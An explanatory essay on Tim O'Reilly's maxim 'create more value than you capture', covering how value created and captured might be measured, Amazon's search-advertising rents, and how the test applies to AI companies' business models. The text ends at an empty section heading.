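# Tim O'Reilly's "create more value than you capture" as a test for AI companies

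## What the maxim means and how it could be measured

"Create more value than you capture" is a business maxim associated with Tim O'Reilly, who founded the technology publisher O'Reilly Media and helped popularise open source software and the idea of "Web 2.0". A company follows the maxim when customers, suppliers, workers and the public together gain something from its business beyond what its owners keep. O'Reilly has judged Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon by it, and has more recently made similar arguments about companies that build generative AI. Its usefulness as a test depends on whether anyone can measure the value a company creates and the value it captures.

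### From a joke at a retreat to a test for companies

O'Reilly (2019), in *life advice from tim oreilly*, credited the maxim to Brian Erwin, then his vice president of marketing, who came up with it at a company retreat in about 2000. In an interview with the entrepreneur Eric Ries, included in LTSE's *Curated conversations*, O'Reilly said he had been telling his managers at the retreat about internet billionaires who started their companies with the help of an O'Reilly book. He joked that they got billions while the publisher got 35 dollars. Erwin answered that the firm created more value than it captured, and the firm adopted the phrase.

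In January 2009, during the financial crisis, O'Reilly set out the maxim at length in *Work on Stuff that Matters* (O'Reilly, 2009), as the second of three "litmus tests" for choosing what to work on. He thought that most businesses passed, but that Bernard Madoff's fraud and the Wall Street executives who paid themselves bonuses while wrecking the economy did not. He praised the Grameen Bank, which makes very small loans to poor people, and contrasted it with failed lenders such as Washington Mutual, which in his view had come to care more about what they captured for themselves. His longest example was Microsoft, which had helped small software firms to flourish for years. Then, he wrote, it began to capture more than it created: it collected monopoly rents (income above what a competitive market would pay) while PC makers scraped by, and it copied the features of successful start-ups into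 its own products. In his view, Google had yet to face the test.

In a 2012 talk called "The Clothesline Paradox", O'Reilly added an argument about value that never appears in anyone's accounts. The talk took its name from a 1975 essay by the environmentalist Steve Baer, whose point O'Reilly retold in *Supermoney*, a chapter of his 2017 book *WTF?: What's the Future and Why It's Up to Us*. When a household swaps its electric dryer for a clothesline, the nation's electricity consumption falls, but the statistics don't count the solar energy that dries the clothes. O'Reilly's other examples of uncounted value are open scientific research and the material that internet users post for free and cable companies charge others to reach. A company judged by the maxim may therefore give far more value than its accounts show, and it may also depend on value it never paid for.

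In December of that year he told Wired, in *Tim O'Reilly's Key to Creating the Next Big Thing*, that entrepreneurs need a commons the way crops need soil, and that dominant companies take more from it than they put back. He also recalled urging Eric Schmidt of Google to judge the company by the maxim instead of its motto, "Don't be evil", because "One is measurable, the other more subjective." He did not explain how to measure a company against the maxim.

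The maxim had become a theme by the time of *WTF?*, whose index lists seven places for it. The fullest statement is in chapter 16, *Work on Stuff That Matters*, which reuses the title and much of the text of the 2009 post and presents the maxim as the second of four tests. O'Reilly writes that most businesses that prosper create value for their communities and customers, and that the most successful often do so by building a platform on which outsiders can pursue their own projects. He tells founders to count the people they employ in fulfilling jobs, the customers who make a living with the product, the competitors they have enabled, and the people who benefited but gave nothing back. He says that solving a big problem is the test for someone starting out, and that creating more value than you capture is "the harder test" for anyone who wants to build something that lasts. Unlike the post,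 the chapter leaves out Microsoft and includes a passage addressed to investors.

O'Reilly offers the maxim as a moral rule, as business advice and as a forecast, and does not keep the three apart. In the Stanford talk *Obligation to Create Value*, O'Reilly (2013) told students that anyone in business has an obligation to create value, and a minute later that a business which creates value for others will succeed. He makes the forecast most plainly in a post quoted by the industry blog SEO Book in *Create more value than you capture*. Companies that start capturing more value than they create, he writes, lose ground until "someone displaces them", which may take a while "but it happens eventually".

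The forecast that takers eventually fail is the weakest of these, though the moral rule doesn't depend on it. "Eventually" has no date, so no surviving company can count against the forecast. O'Reilly did badly when he was more specific. He told Wired in 2012 that Apple was going to "lose its mojo" because it tried to own too much, but his 2021 essay for O'Reilly Media, "Checking Jeff Bezos's Math", put Apple's profits at three times Amazon's. Microsoft also survived. In the LTSE interview, O'Reilly credits its chief executive, Satya Nadella, with taking it back to its roots of enabling other people. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because a company's decline confirms it and a recovery can be explained as a change in behavior.

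### Value created and value captured

The value a company creates is what everyone affected gains compared with their next best alternative, and the value it captures is the part it keeps for its owners. For example, a publisher sells a programming manual that has no rival for $40 to a buyer who would pay up to $100. The publisher pays the author and the printer $25 in total, but they would have accepted as little as $15, which is what their time and paper would have earned elsewhere. The value created is $100 minus $15, or $85. The buyer gains $60 ($100 minus the $40 price), the author and printer gain $10, and the publisher captures the remaining $15, about 18 percent of the total.

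The price does not affect the total value created as long as the buyer still buys. At $90 the manual creates the same $85, but the publisher now keeps $65 and the buyer $10. Only the price and the $25 appear in the publisher's books. The $100 and the $15 are facts about what people would have done, which is the main reason the maxim is hard to measure.

O'Reilly has never specified which comparison he means, and his examples call for different ones. The simplest compares the total value created with the amount captured. The publisher passes at both $40 ($85 created against $15 captured) and $90 ($85 against $65). A group-by-group comparison checks whether users, suppliers, workers and society each end up better off. Suppose the printer's waste does $20 of damage to a neighbour's field. The total falls to $65, still well above the publisher's $15, but the neighbour has lost $20 and gained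 nothing. O'Reilly's complaint about Madoff fits this comparison. His complaint about Microsoft fits better with a comparison over time, which tracks whether the company's share grows from year to year at other people's expense. Only this comparison detects a problem with the price rise from $40 to $90, because at $90 the buyer still gains a little and the total created still exceeds what the publisher captures.

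In *Supermoney* O'Reilly complained that companies routinely report what they capture for owners but hardly ever what they create for others, and he called for a standard ratio of the two. His own first attempts show how easy it is to get such a ratio wrong. Google's economists estimated that the company had raised its American customers' economic activity by $165 billion in 2015. O'Reilly compared this with Google's $34.8 billion in US revenue, a ratio of almost five to one. But the $165 billion consists mainly of advertisers' extra sales, and advertisers have to pay for the goods they sell. For Kickstarter, the crowdfunding site, he compared $5.3 billion raised for projects with roughly $250 million in fees, a ratio of about twenty to one. Kickstarter charges 5 percent, so that ratio mostly restates its fee. Neither ratio accounts for what customers would have gained from their next best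 alternative.

### Amazon's accounts for 2020

A better case is Amazon's *To our shareowners* from April 2021, Jeff Bezos's last annual letter as chief executive. He wrote that to succeed in business "you have to create more than you consume", and he tried to estimate what each group had gained from Amazon in 2020.

| Group | Gain in 2020 | How Bezos reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | $21 billion | Net income |
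| Employees | $91 billion | Pay, benefits and payroll taxes |
| Third-party sellers | $25 billion | Low end of an internal estimate of their profits |
| Customers | $164 billion | $126 billion of shoppers' time, $38 billion for cloud customers |
| Total | $301 billion | |

On these figures, Amazon's owners captured 7 percent of the value, and everyone else got more than $13 for each dollar the owners kept. The customer figure, over half of the total, is a very rough estimate. Bezos assumed that a member of Prime, Amazon's subscription scheme, saves 75 hours a year by not driving to shops. He valued each hour at $10, subtracted the subscription price and multiplied by 200 million members. For the cloud business, he assumed that customers save 30 percent on computing costs, which gave $19 billion. He then doubled that to allow for faster software development, a benefit he said he had no reasonable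 way to estimate.

O'Reilly liked the sentiment but "struggle[d] a bit" with the arithmetic. He accepted net income as the right figure for shareholders, since the rise in Amazon's share price came from other investors, not from Amazon. He objected most sharply to Bezos including wages among the "bottom lines", because pay is an employee's top line, from which the employee still has to cover the cost of living. He thought the true bottom line was negative for many of Amazon's lower-paid workers, and noted that a significant fraction of warehouse staff needed government assistance. The definition of value created instead requires subtracting what each worker would have earned in the next best job, but that would also leave much less than $91 billion.

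O'Reilly also pointed out that Bezos had left society at large out of his tally, although taxpayers were in effect supplementing Amazon's wages and the company had set aside only $2.9 billion for tax, about 11.8 percent of its $24.2 billion pre-tax income. O'Reilly did not estimate society's net gain or loss.

The corrections make very little difference to the overall comparison. Removing the employees' $91 billion raises the owners' share from 7 percent to 10, and also cutting the customers' gain by nine-tenths raises that share to only about a third. A large enough uncounted harm to society could reverse the result, but O'Reilly's essay describes none near that size.

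O'Reilly saw two signs that Amazon's share was growing and its sellers' share was shrinking. Sellers paid Amazon $53.8 billion for services in 2019 and $80.5 billion in 2020, a rise of 50 percent, while he estimated that their revenue after those fees grew by 44 percent. Amazon's "other income", mostly advertising that the same sellers buy, grew by 52 percent to $21.5 billion. He added that much of the advertising was a zero-sum contest for positions that Amazon had once awarded on price, popularity and ratings.

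The shift in fees is smaller than those growth rates suggest. O'Reilly put sellers' total sales at almost $300 billion, which means fees took about 27 percent of sales in 2020. His growth rates imply about 26 percent for 2019. He estimated sellers' own margins at 8 to 13 percent, which is higher than the 5 to 8 percent usual for American retailers and manufacturers, if Amazon was counting net income. A rise in fees of less than a percentage point in one year is a reason to look at the following years, but it doesn't prove that Amazon took too much, and O'Reilly himself said it was difficult to tell for sure.

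### Whether any company could fail

A serious objection to the total comparison is that almost every company passes it, as Amazon easily does, so passing tells us next to nothing. O'Reilly half concedes this when he writes that most businesses that prosper create value for others. He also cites the best evidence for it, a 2004 estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that from 1948 to 2001 innovating firms kept only 2.2 percent of the total value of technological advances as profit from innovation. The rest went to other people, largely through lower prices and better goods. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a short account of the work published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, ties it to the dot-com bubble, when investors may have overestimated how much of the gain the new internet firms could keep. The 2.2 percent is an average over half a century, and a dominant platform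 may keep much more, but even a firm that kept twenty times the average would pass.

There is also a theoretical reason. In *Value-based Business Strategy*, Brandenburger and Stuart (1996) defined a firm's "added value" as the total that buyers, suppliers and firms can create together, minus what the rest could create without that firm. They showed that under certain conditions a firm cannot capture more than its added value. In the manual example, if a rival publisher brought out a manual that the buyer valued at $90, with the same suppliers at the same $15, the others could create $75 without the first publisher. With it they create $85, so its added value is $10, and it can no longer keep the $15 it kept before. If it tried to keep even $12, the others would have $73 to share, less than the $75 they could create by themselves, and they would leave.

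A monopolist can capture more because nobody can replace it, but the most it can take from a trade is the whole gain. O'Reilly's charge that Microsoft captured more value than it created can therefore be literally true only if Microsoft did enough harm outside its own sales, for instance to the start-ups it crushed. He more likely meant that Microsoft's share of the value had grown too large. Comparing the total value created with the total captured will identify a fraudster like Madoff, whose customers were wrong about what they were buying, or a heavy polluter, but it cannot rank ordinary successful companies.

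The group-by-group comparison is still useful despite the objection, but in fewer cases than it seems. Willing buyers and sellers will usually come out ahead, because people who are free to walk away from a bad deal mostly do. The comparison is more informative when a group never agreed to the deal, cannot leave, or has poor alternatives because the company destroyed the better ones. In that last case, the result depends on the choice of baseline. A seller may be better off on a marketplace than off it today, but worse off than if the marketplace had never driven the other outlets out of business.

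The comparison over time also remains usable, and it is the easiest to make. An outsider needs to know only whether the company's share is growing or shrinking, not what a shopper's time is worth, and companies already publish some of the figures, such as fees and advertising revenue. But a company can earn a larger share by providing more services. The fees in Amazon's accounts pay for services, and if sellers bought more of them in 2020, part of the extra $26.7 billion was a fair price for those additional services. Separating that part from the rest would require sellers' actual sales and profits for each year, but Amazon did not disclose their sales or which measure of profit it had used.

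## When a platform's share becomes a rent

When a company's share of the value grows because it has power over people who cannot leave, economists call the extra income economic rent. O'Reilly has studied the rents of digital platforms with Mariana Mazzucato and Ilan Strauss, economists at University College London. They need a stricter benchmark for this work than the maxim provides.

### Reward and contribution

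O'Reilly (2024), in *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents*, defines economic rent as income above the competitive market rate that someone collects because of unequal ownership, information or power. His example is a patented drug. While the patent lasts, nobody else may sell the drug, so its maker can charge a high price. When the patent expires, generic versions bring the price down, and the size of the drop shows the size of the rent.

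He also quotes Mazzucato and the economist Josh Ryan-Collins, who write that if a reward is "larger than their contribution to value creation", the difference may be rent. This definition can give a different figure for rent than a comparison with the competitive price. Suppose a patient would pay up to $200 for a course of a drug that costs $20 to make. The patented price is $120, and generic competition would bring it down to $20. Leaving research costs aside, each course creates $180 of value, of which the company captures $100 and the patient gains $80. Measured against the competitive price, the whole $100 is rent. But the generic price includes nothing for inventing the drug. If $30 a course would be a fair reward for the invention, including the risk of failure, the rent is $70.

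On either figure the company satisfies O'Reilly's maxim, because $180 is more than $100, and the patient is better off too. Mazzucato and Ryan-Collins, however, compare what a company captures with what the company itself contributed, which is usually much less than the total value created. A drug company that captures between $30 and $180 a course therefore collects a rent, even though it creates more value than it captures.

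Deciding what a company contributed is difficult. One possible measure is Brandenburger and Stuart's "added value", the amount that would disappear without the company. By that measure a monopolist contributes the whole gain from a trade, so it could never collect a rent, however high its price. Mazzucato (2019) attributed less to companies, arguing that digital platforms exploited technologies first developed by the public sector, and that their market position now lets them extract "massive rents from consumers and workers alike". If taxpayers deserve part of the credit for a product, the company's contribution is smaller and its rent is larger. The $30 in the drug example is therefore partly a judgement about fairness that accounts cannot settle.

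In reflections published by the Rockefeller Foundation, O'Reilly described how the collaboration began. He wanted a theory of how companies abuse their position to "keep more of that value than they should", and he and Mazzucato explored how the concept of economic rents could apply to digital markets. The quoted phrase is close to the maxim, and in his 2009 post on the maxim he had already accused Microsoft of collecting monopoly rents. But the 2024 essay never quotes the maxim, and its benchmark comes from Mazzucato and Ryan-Collins.

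The project's own descriptions also use Mazzucato's vocabulary. Strauss (2024) placed the research within a wider investigation into "value creation and value extraction by large technology companies" in the slides for a talk, *Can advertising on Amazon create harms?*. *Algorithmic Rents* (Cambridge University Press, 2024), which announces a public discussion of the work, names Mazzucato as principal investigator and summarises her 2018 book *The Value of Everything* as an argument for rewarding value creation over value extraction. The maxim probably explains why O'Reilly cared about the question, but the theory of value in this research is mostly Mazzucato's.

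### Rising tide and robber baron rents

O'Reilly objects only to some rents. Following the economist Joseph Schumpeter, he accepts that an innovator will earn unusually high profits until others catch up. He calls these profits "rising tide rents" when the innovation also enriches customers, suppliers and even competitors. "Robber baron rents" mainly benefit whoever has the power to demand them, as when a feudal lord sent troops to collect his share of the harvest. O'Reilly describes the modern equivalent as a demand to "pay us, or you'll effectively disappear from search."

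He thinks technology companies tend to move from one kind of rent to the other. In a new market, they grow by solving problems for users and attracting an ecosystem of suppliers, developers and creators who make the platform worth using. Then the market fills up. The share of American adults who used the internet rose from about 60 percent in 2000 to nearly 80 percent in 2011, but was 83 percent in both 2013 and 2014. Investors still expected profits to grow, and executives and staff held stock options that would lose value if they didn't, so the companies began extracting more money from their existing users and suppliers. In time this should create an opportunity for newcomers with a better offer, and O'Reilly sees OpenAI and Anthropic as those newcomers.

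O'Reilly cites Amazon's results for the last quarter of 2023 as evidence that the company has reached the extractive stage. Online sales revenue grew by 9 percent, seller fees by 20 percent and advertising by 27 percent. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the 9 percent measures Amazon's own retail sales, not those of the sellers who pay the fees. He also predicts that Amazon will lose customers "sooner or later" unless it cuts back its rents, a claim as hard to disprove as his earlier forecasts about companies that take too much.

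The writer Cory Doctorow calls a similar decline "enshittification", a word O'Reilly borrows. In *Big Tech's "attention rents"* (2023), on his blog Pluralistic, he describes a platform that locks in its users and then uses them as bait for business customers. Once neither group can easily leave, the platform shifts value from both to its shareholders. He calls this a form of rent-seeking.

O'Reilly and Doctorow disagree about why platforms start extracting rents. O'Reilly blames slowing growth and the demands of investors. Doctorow blames a lack of restraints on companies, which face too little competition and weak regulation and can block tools, such as ad blockers, that users could use to protect themselves. Doctorow also has no equivalent of O'Reilly's "rising tide rent", since he defines profit as income from making or doing something and rent as income from owning what others need.

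Amazon's record fits Doctorow's explanation somewhat better. By O'Reilly's own estimate, sellers' revenue was still growing quickly in 2020, but Amazon's "other income," which was mostly advertising, grew even faster. The pandemic may make that year a poor guide, but the difference suggests that a platform with enough power can raise its take before its market is saturated.

### How a platform earns a rent from attention

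O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato use the term "algorithmic attention rent" for what a platform gains by steering users towards results that serve the platform better than the users. Their theory starts from the political scientist Herbert Simon's 1971 observation that attention becomes scarce when information is plentiful. Shoppers can't look through millions of products, so they leave the sorting to an algorithm. If its ranking serves them well, they learn to choose from the top of the page without looking much further. According to Strauss, people spend 57 percent of their viewing time on what they can see before scrolling.

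That habit lets the platform sell the top of the page. It can put paid results there and push down the "organic" ones, which its algorithm selected as the best matches. A seller who used to earn a high position through low prices and good reviews now has to buy it. The shopper either spends time scrolling past the advertisements or chooses something more expensive or worse.

Suppose the best match for a search is a $30 kettle that is worth $40 to the shopper, who would gain $10 by buying it. A rival seller pays the platform $3 to put a $35 kettle in first place. The shopper buys that kettle, which is worth $39 to them, and gains $4. The shopper is still better off than with no kettle, so a group-by-group comparison with that baseline shows no harm. But the shopper is $6 worse off than they would have been with the platform's own best ranking, and the theory depends on using that ranking as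 the baseline.

Shoppers rely on a platform's ranking to judge which products are good, so they may keep clicking inferior ones when the platform puts those first. A common objection is that "competition is just a click away", so shoppers will leave a site whose results get worse. Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato (2024) reply in *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents* that this assumes shoppers are well informed and can search with almost no effort.

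Some evidence suggests that shoppers are warier than this. UC Riverside (2023) described a study of 448,417 listings for 8,720 products on a large Indian shopping platform. Shoppers were more likely to click on and buy a product near the top of the results when its listing was organic than when it was an advertisement. They evidently don't extend all of their trust in the ranking to paid places. But an advertisement can still pay off for a seller whose product would otherwise sit far down the page, and shoppers can only discount the advertisements they notice. Consumers' Checkbook, an American consumer group, searched for 50 products on Amazon and found that half of what it saw was paid promotion, labeled so poorly that it was nearly indistinguishable from other listings.

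### The Amazon search study

Rock, Strauss and colleagues, including O'Reilly and Mazzucato, tested the theory on Amazon in *Behind the clicks* (2024). They examined the results of more than 2,000 searches and the three most-clicked products in each. They then estimated how much a product's price, quality and place on the screen influenced clicks, adjusting for how prominent each place was.

Prominence and relevance both strongly predicted clicks. In the five most prominent positions, four of which were typically advertisements, shoppers paid less attention to price and relevance than elsewhere. The most-clicked advertised products cost 17 percent more on average than their organic counterparts and were about a third less relevant. O'Reilly describes this difference in relevance as 33 percent lower in Amazon's own ranking, which weighs quality, price and popularity.

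The drop in sensitivity matters most for the theory, because a platform can keep showing worse results only if shoppers fail to react to them. The headline figures are harder to interpret. A more expensive product may be better in ways that the ranking misses, and shoppers who click may not buy. Part of the gap in relevance comes from the comparison itself, since sellers whose products already rank first have the least reason to pay for placement. Neither figure measures what shoppers would have bought without advertisements.

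O'Reilly also overstates how much of the page the advertisements fill. He writes that a typical page of Amazon results has 16 advertisements and four organic results, but his source, Kaziukėnas's *Amazon Is Burying Organic Search Results*, was describing only the first twenty products. Yu's *The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising* (2024) found that a desktop page usually had 60 places, 12 of them sponsored, not counting special panels such as "editorial picks". However, the first four places were usually sponsored.

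### Whether the advertisements leave anyone worse off

Yu, an economist then at Stanford, made the most serious attempt to answer this. For two months in 2022, Yu collected Amazon's results for several thousand popular search terms six times a day, more than a million pages in all. The top advertised products cost 16 percent more than their organic counterparts, almost the same gap that Rock and colleagues found. Yu then built a model of how shoppers choose, how sellers set prices and bid for advertisements, and how Amazon sets its commission, and used it to simulate a marketplace without advertisements.

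If Amazon kept its commission unchanged, shoppers' gains would rise by 12.6 percent and sellers' profits by 14.1 percent, while Amazon's revenue would fall by 14.8 percent. This supports O'Reilly's claim that sellers pass on part of the cost. Yu estimates that advertised products are often cheaper to supply than organic ones, but that the advertising fee is larger than the saving.

The result reverses once Amazon can respond to a ban on advertisements. In the model, it raises its commission by 4.7 percentage points, which leaves shoppers 4.3 percent and sellers 8.4 percent worse off than they are with advertisements. This is a strong argument against a ban but a much weaker one that Amazon collects no rent, because in the model the company recovers its money by using the same power over sellers to charge a higher commission.

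Yu also found that advertising can inform buyers. Amazon's organic ranking relies partly on past sales and reviews, which new products lack, and in most markets the ranking reflected shoppers' preferences only moderately well. Advertisements helped most where products were new or differed widely. Strauss and his co-authors are more doubtful, since an advertisement for something the algorithm has already ranked may give the shopper no new information.

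The ranking itself may not be a neutral benchmark. Waldfogel (2024) found that Amazon's search results became about ten places less favorable to its own brands in October 2023, a month after the European Union designated it a "gatekeeper" subject to special rules and soon after American regulators sued it. About a quarter of the shift came from the same products moving down, and the rest from changes in which Amazon products appeared. If the earlier ranking favored Amazon's own goods, measuring advertisements against it would understate the harm to shoppers.

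Chernovol raises a more basic objection in *Kirill Chernovol on M. Mazzucato's book "Rent in the Digital Age"*, a 2026 review from the institute that published the book. The three authors treat a gap between paid and organic results as a sign of rent because platforms promised to show users the best matches. A platform might reply that it always meant to balance quality against revenue. Chernovol thinks the three would have to show what users expected and that quality actually fell, and adds that "best" differs from one user to another. The objection has force against using the gap alone as proof of rent, but less against Yu's estimates, which infer what products are worth to shoppers from what they buy. Yu's method does assume that shoppers can judge the products accurately.

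Both sides would limit Amazon's advertising. Yu found that shoppers and sellers would do best with some advertisements, but fewer than Amazon shows now, and favored a cap over a ban. O'Reilly and his co-authors, according to Chernovol, propose reserving some of the most prominent places for organic results. The evidence supports a more modest charge than O'Reilly's: Amazon sells more of the page than is good for shoppers and sellers, but some of the advertising helps them. Even this conclusion is provisional, because Yu's figures cover only the short run and assume that Amazon's current commission is the best one for Amazon.

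### The American cases against Amazon

In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon for illegally maintaining a monopoly. Part of its complaint closely resembles the theory of attention rents. As Yu quotes it, the FTC alleged that Amazon replaced relevant results with paid ones and deliberately increased "junk ads that worsen search quality". The case has not reached trial. According to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*, the two sides are disputing whether to keep the late March 2027 start date, after a California judge called the January date for a separate state trial unrealistic.

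The FTC and 22 states brought another case against Amazon on August 31, 2026 (Selyukh, *The U.S. sues Amazon again*, 2026). They accuse it of manipulating the prices that brands and sellers pay for advertisements, including sponsored listings in search results. The alleged overcharge is $20 billion (TechSpot, *The FTC says Amazon secretly overcharged sellers by $20 billion*, 2026). The regulators have since alleged that Amazon secretly raised some prices by as much as 250 percent (Law360, *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%*).

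Yu's model assumes that a seller who wins an ad placement pays the next-highest bid for each click. If the allegations are true, that assumption may be wrong, and sellers may have lost more to advertising than Yu estimated. The hardest question in the research is whether advertisements made the search results worse, and the regulators could win the new case without answering it. A seller whom Amazon secretly overcharged has lost money whether or not the shopper ended up with a worse product.

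## Applying the test to AI companies' business models

*What Happened to Silicon Valley?* (O'Reilly, 2026), a lecture published in November, traces the technology industry's move from serving customers to extracting value and connects this to the AI boom. O'Reilly seldom quotes the maxim when he writes about AI, but he draws the same contrast between creating and capturing value. Across several essays, he argues that investors are paying for AI and will want a return, that the stock market pushes companies to capture more, that centralized industries capture the value decentralized ones create, and that gains have to reach ordinary people as income.

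### Who pays for the build-out

In *AI Has an Uber Problem*, O'Reilly (2024) compares AI companies with the ride-hailing firms Uber and Lyft. In his account, venture capitalists gave the two firms billions of dollars, which the firms spent on cheap rides until they had driven out the competition. Sidecar, which had pioneered the use of GPS to match passengers with drivers, couldn't raise enough money to keep up. Uber and Lyft then became profitable by raising prices sharply. O'Reilly objects that investors picked the winners before passengers and drivers could. He expects the same in AI, where he says investors hope for a hundredfold return.

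In a 2025 essay for O'Reilly Media, he added that investors, more than users, were paying for the AI build-out, and called a product that users can't afford without harm to others "a recipe for breaking bad". The essay also includes an analysis generated by Google's Gemini model, according to which AI companies had already begun to squeeze free users and online creators. O'Reilly wrote that he was "a bit more hopeful".

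A company that sells below cost does very well on O'Reilly's test. Suppose a service costs $30 a month to run, is worth $50 to the user and sells for $20. It creates $20 of value, the user gains $30 and the owners lose $10. If the price later rises to $45, the service still creates $20 of value, but the owners now keep $15 and the user $5. As with the programming manual, only a comparison over time shows the change.

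Users have started to pay much more than he expected. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. That revenue makes it hard to argue that AI has no paying customers, although some customers are start-ups spending investors' money.

Revenue doesn't show whether customers cover a company's costs. OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, according to the New York Times article *OpenAI Is Growing Fast and Burning Through Piles of Money*. Both sales and spending on computing have grown greatly since then. A developer can also profit from every answer its model gives and still lose money overall, because it is paying to train the next model.

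The comparison with Uber is weakest on how the capital is spent. O'Reilly approves of using capital for the "hard costs" of building something new, as Tesla did with factories and SpaceX with rockets. He defends Facebook's early fundraising because it paid for data centers rather than subsidized prices. He also accepts that training large models is expensive. By his own standard, money spent on research and data centers is legitimate, and his objection applies only to money used to hold prices below running costs. Nobody outside the companies can say how much is used that way.

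The investor subsidy is a good reason to expect AI companies to try to extract more value later, but whether they succeed depends on how easily their customers can leave. If several developers offer similar models, none can raise its price far without losing customers, and the investors bear the loss. O'Reilly made a related point in 2017, when he cited the economist Carlota Perez's argument that financial bubbles have accompanied every technological revolution and paid for much of what it needed.

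### Supermoney and Anthropic's listing

O'Reilly calls highly valued company stock "supermoney", a term he took from the financial writer George Goodman. When he wrote his chapter on it (available from O'Reilly Media), a dollar of annual profit corresponded to about $26 of stock value for the average large American company and $188 for Amazon. A company can use that stock to hire engineers and buy competitors. O'Reilly's own firm once tried to buy a business it valued at about $13 million, but a bidder with highly valued stock bought it for $40 million. O'Reilly has also benefited from such stock. In 1995 he sold GNN, an early web business, to AOL for $15 million, and the stock he received as part of the price rose to $50 million.

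O'Reilly worries, as he later did about platforms, that paying staff in stock pushes a company to keep growing and to seek "complete market dominance and value capture". In 2017 he thought that even founders with voting control would feel this pressure. He takes a different view of Elon Musk, arguing in *How Elon Musk used capitalism to build a corporate empire* that market discipline has become the way a founder escapes control.

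A company's market value reflects what investors expect of its future, which is easy to confuse with the value it has captured from customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on November 19, 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that it offered 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in total, and that the first day's closing price valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Fortune reported in December that the shares had fallen below $83 within a week but were about 45 percent above it by December 4. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price and about $2.2 trillion at the December price. The increase of nearly $700 billion came from investors changing their minds about Anthropic's future, not from customers' payments.

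The price is still informative because it is a bet on how much value the company will capture. At the average ratio in O'Reilly's chapter, $26 of stock for each dollar of profit, Anthropic would need to earn about $67 billion a year to be worth $1.75 trillion. Buyers at that price expect either that it will eventually earn profits on that scale or that they can sell their shares to someone else who believes it will.

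O'Reilly's description of supermoney as created "out of thin air" is too harsh for at least one of his examples, Amazon. The company was worth $356 billion at the end of 2016, when its annual profit was just under $2.4 billion. In 2020 it earned $21 billion, so the 2016 buyers had made a good forecast and paid only about 17 times the profit of four years later.

Investors don't necessarily object when a company leaves more value to others. They accepted years of thin profits at Amazon because the business was growing, and a company can grow by serving more people without taking a larger share from each. In O'Reilly's account, platforms start extracting value when their growth slows. AI revenue is rising quickly, so that may not happen for some time.

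### Open protocols and economies of scale

In "AI and the Next Economy", a 2026 essay for O'Reilly Media, O'Reilly writes, "Decentralization creates value; centralization captures it." He supports the claim with a history of computing. The personal computer broke IBM's hold on the industry, Microsoft built a new monopoly on top of it, and open source software and the internet's open protocols then undermined Microsoft. Some of the companies that flourished on the open internet later became gatekeepers themselves. In AI, he sees a few investors choosing the winners at the start, which he compares to central planning.

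O'Reilly's alternative is an "architecture of participation", a system designed so that anyone can add to it without a gatekeeper's permission. In *Reclaiming our Freedom in the AI Era*, O'Reilly (2026) explains the idea using the Unix operating system. Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie designed Unix with a small core surrounded by cooperating programs, and anyone could write another program or replace a standard one.

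O'Reilly sees a similar opportunity in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. In a March 2026 essay for O'Reilly Media, he wrote that before MCP, chatbot companies were racing to become the one dominant platform, as Windows had been for PCs. With a shared protocol, a developer can build a tool once and offer it to users of many models, so many companies can succeed.

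Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, more directly limit what a company can capture. Suppose a job is worth $100 to a customer if a closed model does it and $85 if an open-weight model does, and either model costs $5 to run. If the customer can get the open model for $5, the closed model's owner adds only $15 of value and can charge at most $20. Without the open model, it could charge up to $100.

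Open models are difficult to fund because a developer that gives one away cannot recover the cost of training by charging for access. Large companies can spread the cost of one training run over a huge number of users. O'Reilly concedes that economies of scale can make concentration more efficient, and that centralization is an advantage in a mature economy. He objects to it early on, when nobody yet knows which products people will want. In 2024 he pointed out that smaller open models, adapted to a particular subject, could do much of the work more cheaply. That gives specialists a way into the market, but it doesn't help a customer who needs the most capable model.

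O'Reilly praises Google's search engine and Amazon's marketplace for the value they created in their early years, though both were centralized services. Both companies grew up on the web's open protocols, but those protocols did not stop them from becoming gatekeepers. The same could happen with MCP if thousands of developers can offer tools but a few chatbots determine which tools people see.

A company can also compete with the developers who depend on it. O'Reilly complained in 2024 that OpenAI charged entrepreneurs to build on its models while moving quickly into the most profitable uses, such as image generation and programming. This complaint resembles his old charge that Microsoft copied the features of successful start-ups. An open protocol doesn't prevent such competition either, though it helps those entrepreneurs switch to another model.

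### Wages and demand

The same 2026 essay argues that AI's gains must circulate through the economy. An economy has to match production with demand, and people who lose their jobs to AI also lose the income they used to buy things. O'Reilly's model is Henry Ford, who helped create customers for mass-produced goods by paying higher wages and shortening working hours. He wants companies that adopt AI to share the gains through higher pay, shorter hours, profit-sharing or retraining.

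A single company has little reason to follow Ford's example. If a firm pays a worker an extra $1,000 and the worker spends $100 of it on the firm's products, the firm has lost at least $900. Higher wages can sustain demand across an economy, but each employer would prefer that other employers pay them. O'Reilly seems to recognize this, since he also suggests that governments consider lower taxes on labor and higher taxes on capital gains.

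O'Reilly calls demand "the central macroeconomic constraint", which goes too far. Demand depends on dividends, business investment and government transfers as well as wages, so a very unequal economy could still have enough of it to keep going. Displaced workers may also find other jobs. Fairness and political stability, which O'Reilly also raises, are stronger arguments for sharing the gains.

Whether an AI company satisfies the maxim depends partly on what happens to displaced workers. Suppose an employer replaces a worker who earns $60,000 a year with an AI service that does the same job for $10,000 a year and costs its developer $4,000 to run. The employer gains $50,000 and the developer $6,000. If the worker finds another job at $45,000, the worker loses $15,000 and the total value created is $41,000. If the worker finds no job, the loss is $60,000 and the total is minus $4,000. The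 developer's accounts would be the same in both cases.

In *Human-Pilled*, O'Reilly (2026) complains that AI companies' economists study job losses but not how to create new economic opportunities for people. In the example above, whether the AI service creates any value depends on such an opportunity.

### What AI users gain

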